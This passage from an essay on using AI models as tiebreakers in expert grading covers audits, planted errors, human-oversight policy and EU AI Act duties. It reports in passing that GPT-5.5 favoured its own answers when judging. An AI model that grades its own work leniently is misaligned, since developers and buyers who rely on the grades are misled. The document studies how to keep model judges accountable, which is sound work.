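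To handle uneven reliability, Kim proposes reviewing more items where the model is worse at predicting human judgments. For two groups of 500 items with R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the plan with the fewest reviews needs 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. A plan with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second takes about twice as many reviews and is no more precise. But compared with reviewing both groups at the same rate, Kim's approach saves only about 13% of reviews at most in Kim's examples. The stronger reason to sample contested items separately is to learn how the model performs on them.

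### Planted errors

A team can use blind audits to test the model, and planted errors to test the reviewers who see its verdicts and are supposed to catch its mistakes. To plant errors, the team adds a few deliberately wrong verdicts to the reviewers' queue, counts how many they reject, and removes the planted verdicts before release.

Dong and colleagues planted errors carefully. They altered at most three of the ten scores for each video, made the altered scores look like the rest, and didn't tell the raters that any were false. They still had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors as invalid, so a team should have a second expert confirm that each one is wrong. Planted errors need a clear answer, so they test raters' attention rather than their skill at settling disputes.

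The raters in that study caught 44%. If two reviewers each catch 44% independently, at least one of them catches

1 − 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 69%

Reviewers probably don't miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the planted errors are easy and each of two reviewers catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 8%. Each reviewer still catches 44% overall, but together they catch only about 56%. They may catch even fewer between them if both have read the same persuasive explanation from the model.

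Different model judges can make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident mistakes by one automatic judge and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if errors were independent. Nobody has measured this overlap among expert reviewers, but a team can do so by checking whether its reviewers miss the same planted errors.

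Checkers that work differently may miss fewer of the same errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into the actions of medical AI agents. A rule-based program caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about the share expected if their misses were independent. A physician paired with a program that checks doses might therefore catch more errors than two physicians would, at least among errors that a rule can describe.

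### Which measures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Score correction from a random audit | Proofs, simulations and some real data; weak with few human labels |
| Planning the number of reviews | Kim's formula and worked examples; no field trial |
| Planted errors | Dong and colleagues tested them on 12 raters in one study; untested as a routine check |
| Blind grading before any model output | In use; experiments show that seeing advice first changes judgements |
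| Hold, absorb and novel | One annotator and 40 comments; its use to log deference is a proposal |
| Full dispute record and "unresolved" status | Parts are in use; no test of whether they change anyone's decisions |

The statistical measures have the best support, but they correct an average, not individual labels. If a developer's answer loses a point because of a bad verdict, correcting the overall score does not help that developer.

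### Cost, fatigue and unreliable experts

For small projects, the expert grading needed for an audit is a decisive reason to drop the model tiebreaker. On a benchmark of 911 items with 222 disputes, two auditors who each re-grade 160 items produce 320 grades, while a third physician could settle every dispute with 222. Larger projects are different because the audit hardly has to grow. With 5,000 disputes, auditing 100 of them still gives a margin of error of about 9 points.

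Teams can also direct expert time to the items most likely to need it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ranked items by how far a recalculated label differed from the original, and physicians reviewed 50 from that list. He et al. used a few hours of expert time on cases that divided the models. Both methods are sensible ways to find bad labels or unclear rules, but neither gives a random sample, so a team can't use the results to correct a score.

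Reviewer fatigue is a more serious worry, since a tired auditor's grades look like careful ones. Keeping the record adds work, which teams can limit by asking for written reasons only after the software detects a disagreement, but before either grader sees the other's grade. On the 911 items, that means 444 reasons instead of 1,822. Reasons written after grading may be partly rationalisation, but they are still more informative than none. Logging the minutes spent on each item, as VIDS allows, and repeating a few items unannounced can help a team notice when graders have stopped reading closely.

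The hardest objection is that the experts themselves are unreliable. Kim's framework treats human ratings as the gold standard, which Kim acknowledges is a pragmatic choice in clinical work. If auditors overturn 30% of the model's verdicts, the model may be at fault, or the items may be so open to interpretation that auditors would overturn 30% of anyone's verdicts.

A fair way to compare the model with a senior expert is to assign disputes to them at random, then have auditors re-grade both sets without knowing who settled each dispute. If the auditors reverse 30% of the model's decisions and 10% of the expert's, the model is the worse tiebreaker by their standard. If they reverse 30% of both, the audit provides no evidence that the expert is more accurate. With 100 items in each set, only differences of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. When two careful auditors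 also disagree on an item, a third opinion is unlikely to make the label more certain, so the team should record the item as unresolved.

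## Rules that make an expert answerable for the final grade

An audit can reveal that a model settles disputes badly, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Requiring an expert to sign off every contested grade can still leave most of the decisions to the model if she has little time for each one. Suppose Dr C receives the 222 disputes from the worked example with the model's verdicts already filled in, and has eight working hours to return them. She has about two minutes and ten seconds per dispute. Every label will carry her name, but she will probably have left most of the model's verdicts unchanged.

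### How a signature can do harm

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people overrule the machine when they should, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When US judges departed from an algorithm's advice, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. None of the seven policies that call for "meaningful"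 involvement defines the term. Several of them recommend explaining the machine's output, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

Green also argues that the requirement can make things worse. Because a person will check the tool, officials adopt one they would otherwise reject, and when it fails, they blame that person. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that an agency that trusts a tool so little should improve it or stop using it.

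In State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision. Likewise, if Dr C would settle every dispute the same way without the model's verdict, the verdict is no use to her. If it saves her time, she is relying on it for something, which the team should be able to identify.

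*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is blamed when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but early headlines blamed human error.

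Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish's cases are a few famous accidents, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that a dated record of what Dr C saw, and how long she had, would protect both her and the people who rely on her grades.

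Green's objection applies less well to some kinds of grading. It draws mainly on tools that make predictions, such as whether police will arrest a defendant again. Agencies adopt these tools because they predict better than people, and Green argues that checking such a prediction is harder than making one. But an expert who grades an answer blind is doing the original task herself, often by a standard her own profession sets. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The objection is therefore very strong against a rule that only requires Dr C to sign, and weaker against one that requires her to decide for herself first.

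### What the expert needs

Before anyone can fairly hold Dr C responsible for a grade, she needs:

- enough time to read the answer properly
- the evidence, which includes the whole conversation, the rubric, and both blind grades with their reasons
- competence in the medicine, and some knowledge of how the model tends to go wrong
- the power to overturn any verdict
- no penalty for overturning one

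The operators at Three Mile Island lacked evidence. The US judges could overturn the algorithm's advice, but their record shows that this power isn't enough by itself.

Extra work can be a subtle penalty for overriding a model. Allegheny County requires staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval to override its algorithm, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. If Dr C had to do this for every verdict she overturned but could accept one with a click, she would have a strong incentive to accept. Rules can also push experts to disagree. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats decisions as automated if people agree with the machine too often. A physician with a quota of rejections would end up rejecting some correct verdicts.

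Whoever withholds one of these conditions should answer for the result. If a manager allows only two minutes per dispute, the manager is responsible for the rushed grades, even if Dr C signed them.

### Four rules for graders

The table lists eight rules that would help meet these conditions, and what each needs to work. Only the second has direct support from experiments, which show that seeing a machine's advice first changes people's judgements. The case for the others rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

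| Rule | What it supplies | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A named expert closes every contested grade | Power to overturn | Time and evidence |
| The model's verdict stays hidden until the experts lock their blind grades | Evidence of what each expert thought alone | Someone using the blind grades |
| An expert who abandons a blind grade gives a reason | Evidence for the change | No penalty for a sensible change |
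| "Unresolved" is an allowed outcome | Power to refuse both grades | Time to try to settle the dispute first |
| A set reversal rate suspends the model's role | Power to overturn the model's role as well as its verdicts | Competent auditors who grade blind |
| A new model version needs fresh validation | Evidence about the current model | Time for more grading |
| The tested system's developer doesn't control adjudication | Protection from pressure | Access to the developer's records |
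| Graded parties can appeal | Evidence that the graders missed | Power to reopen a grade |

If a named expert makes the final decision on every disputed grade, no grade is settled by a model's vote alone, and anyone who doubts a grade knows whom to ask. At ten minutes each, the 222 disputes would take Dr C 37 hours. The rule becomes a formality if she can approve the model's verdicts in bulk. It can also make her what Elish calls a crumple zone, a person blamed for failures she had little control over, so the record should name whoever chose the model and set the deadline as well as the expert who made the final decision.

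Hiding the model's verdict keeps it from shaping the first grades. Green says it can help to make people reach a preliminary decision before they see a machine's suggestion. The drawback is that experts who might have benefited from a good suggestion have to take time for a second look. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that a project would gain little from locking the blind grades if it then used only the revised ones. Dr C needs to see the original grades, and should record her own decision before she sees the model's.

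Asking for a reason makes deference harder to hide. It reverses the Allegheny County arrangement, because the expert has to justify giving up her own judgement but needs no special approval to disagree with the machine. But this could discourage Dr B from correcting a real mistake. That risk is smaller if both physicians have already written a reason for their blind grades, because keeping a grade and changing it then each require one explanation. The rule fails if "I agree with the model" counts as a reason, or if Dr B can paste in the model's own explanation, so she should have to cite a passage in the answer or a line in the rubric.

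An "unresolved" option means Dr C doesn't have to invent an answer when the rubric doesn't contain one, but it makes the score less precise. If she leaves 50 of the 911 items unresolved, the lowest and highest possible scores are 5.5 points apart. She may never use the option if her employer wants a complete dataset, or she may use it to clear a backlog of difficult cases. A team can check for both problems by tracking how often each criterion produces unresolved grades. If one criterion produces most of them, it probably needs to be rewritten.

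### Four rules for whoever runs the evaluation

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, give evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and get public approval before using it. Most evaluation teams don't need public approval, but they can take on the same burden of proof. The remaining four rules apply to the organisation because individual graders can't enforce them.

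A team that suspends the model at a set reversal rate can't keep using a bad tiebreaker while it discusses the audit. But the rule also has to specify what happens when the audit is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 20% and auditors re-grade 100 of the 222 contested items:

| Verdicts reversed in the sample | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | Entirely below 20% |
| 15 to 26 | Includes 20% |
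| 27 or more | Entirely above 20% |

If the team suspends the model only when its reversal rate is clearly too high, the model can stay in use with up to 26 reversals in 100 verdicts. If the team instead keeps the model only when the rate is clearly acceptable, 15 reversals are enough to suspend it. The second rule is better for medical or legal grades because it makes those who want to use the model show that it works. It also costs more, since the team needs experts ready to take over. Neither rule constrains the team if it picks the limit after seeing the results. The team should also base the limit on how often auditors reverse a senior expert, because a 10% limit makes little sense if they reverse her 20% of the time.

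Fresh validation matters because a new version can be stricter or more lenient than the last. Auditing 100 contested items for each of four versions a year would take 400 expert grades. The team can first run the new version on items that experts have already re-graded blind, which takes no extra expert time. If the team published those items, though, the model may have seen them in training. The check is worthless if the team compares the new version with the old version's verdicts rather than the experts' grades. It also doesn't help if the hosting company can change the model without changing its name.

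The developer of a tested system has an interest in how disputes end. Even without cheating, it might prefer a judge that grades much as its own system would, and Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. Independent adjudication takes the choice of judge away from the developer, but outside adjudicators cost money and may need access to an unreleased system. They are independent in name only if the developer selects them, pays them and can end their contract after a bad result. A developer can also influence who is blamed. Early news coverage of Three Mile Island relied partly on press releases from the plant's managers, whose own decisions had contributed to the accident.

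Appeals can uncover mistakes that everyone involved in the grading missed, as the teacher in Lowell did with the Massachusetts essays. Green is sceptical of a right to human review because many people lack the means or knowledge to use it, and because it comes after the harm has happened. AI developers usually have the means, but they may not be able to see the answers whose grades they want to contest, because many benchmarks keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The organisers could let an independent reviewer see the items on the developer's behalf. An appeal becomes a formality if the same model decides it, or if the reviewer can't change the label. Since developers will contest only the grades that hurt them, the organisers could re-grade one randomly chosen pass for every appeal they accept.

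### Letting experts write the criteria

Dietz avoids most of these disputes by giving the experts their authority earlier. The process has four steps:

1. An expert reads the systems' answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights important passages or writes notes about them.
2. A model turns each passage or note into a standard question, which the expert can edit. In one example, a note about avocados and crime becomes a question about how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico.
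3. The software shows which answers would match the question, with quotations and a score from 1 to 5, so that the expert can make it broader or narrower.
4. The expert looks at the resulting ranking of the systems and can change how much each category of criteria counts.

If 20 chatbots answered the headache question, the experts could argue about emergency signs once, while writing the criteria, instead of in up to 20 separate disputes. They would also have more time, because their work grows with the number of questions and criteria, not answers. This approach meets the five conditions better than asking Dr C to approve 222 verdicts.

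In the last step, Dietz wants experts to check that the ranking agrees with their own informed judgement of the systems. This can reveal a missing criterion, but an expert who expects a particular system to win could also adjust the weights until it does. The systems' names should therefore stay hidden until the weights are final, which would make this harder. Someone also has to read a sample of complete answers, because experts can't write criteria for every possible error, such as the hundredfold overdose in Farrow and colleagues' study.

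### One expert with the final word

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), a short guide for people who build AI products, has simpler advice. Most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can listen to colleagues but has the final say on what counts as good. Larger organisations, or those working across several cultures or fields, may need more graders and should measure their agreement.

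Giving one expert the final say makes it clear who is responsible, and it costs much less than a panel. A company is also entitled to choose a standard for its own product. If its psychologist wants the chatbot to mention a crisis line in every conversation about self-harm, it doesn't matter much that another psychologist would be less strict.

But relying on one grader hides any disagreement. A benchmark that claims to measure good medical advice in general would then present one physician's view as the profession's. A reasonable compromise is to have a second expert grade a random sample blind. If the two disagree on a quarter of it, the company can still let the first expert decide, but it will know that it has chosen one of several defensible standards.

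### Leaving low-stakes grades to a model

Some grades don't need an expert's signature. For example, a company might test its chatbot every night to check whether the day's changes broke anything. An engineer might lose an hour to a wrong grade, and the next test would probably expose the error. A physician asked to approve thousands of these grades would be wasting her time and would soon stop reading them.

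The company could instead use a validated model judge and make a named manager responsible for the decision to use it, the random audits and any resulting harm. This is more honest than adding a physician's name to grades she hasn't read. It also fits Green's argument that the people who choose a system should answer for how it performs.

Low-stakes grades can later be put to high-stakes uses. A score from the nightly test may appear in an advertisement or help a hospital choose a chatbot. The company should state what the grades are for and have experts settle the contested ones before anyone uses the score for something more serious.

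### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

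These duties cover much of what Dr C needs, but not time or protection from penalties, unless "support" includes them. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In research Green cites, the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, but not for exam grading, that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

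The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of which assessment tools count as high-risk:

| What the AI system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Grades tests or exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Writes progress reports that teachers use when deciding final grades | High-risk |
| Corrects people's mistakes in a language app that leads to no credential | Not covered |
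| Calculates an average from existing grades | Exempt |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' grading for a person to investigate | Exempt |

A model that breaks ties between two examiners would very likely be high-risk, because its verdict decides a student's grade. ETS's check-score method is harder to classify. Like the exempt tool, it sends unusual cases to a person, but it finds them by grading the essays itself.

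The examples aren't exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the category that includes education. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private exam company that introduces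 a model tiebreaker in early 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, unless it adopts a new model version and that counts as a significant change.

All the education examples concern students or applicants. A benchmark grades software, so the oversight duty generally doesn't apply to it, even though a wrong benchmark grade might lead a hospital to buy a worse chatbot.

Even where the duty applies, organisations can treat it as paperwork. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams assume an organisational chart proves human oversight. Such a chart could name Dr C as in charge of contested grades even if she had only two minutes for each.

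Professional rules can assign responsibility where the AI Act doesn't. Ofqual already requires human judgement in marking decisions in England. For AI evaluation, *Principles and Guidelines for the Use of LLM Judges* (2025), by Dietz and eight colleagues, lists 14 ways in which evaluations with model judges fail. These include the rubber-stamp effect and "black-box labeling", in which experts have to reduce a long, complex answer to a single score that is hard to interpret. Benchmark organisers could use the list to choose safeguards. Before testing the first system, they could also publish the name of whoever is responsible for contested grades.
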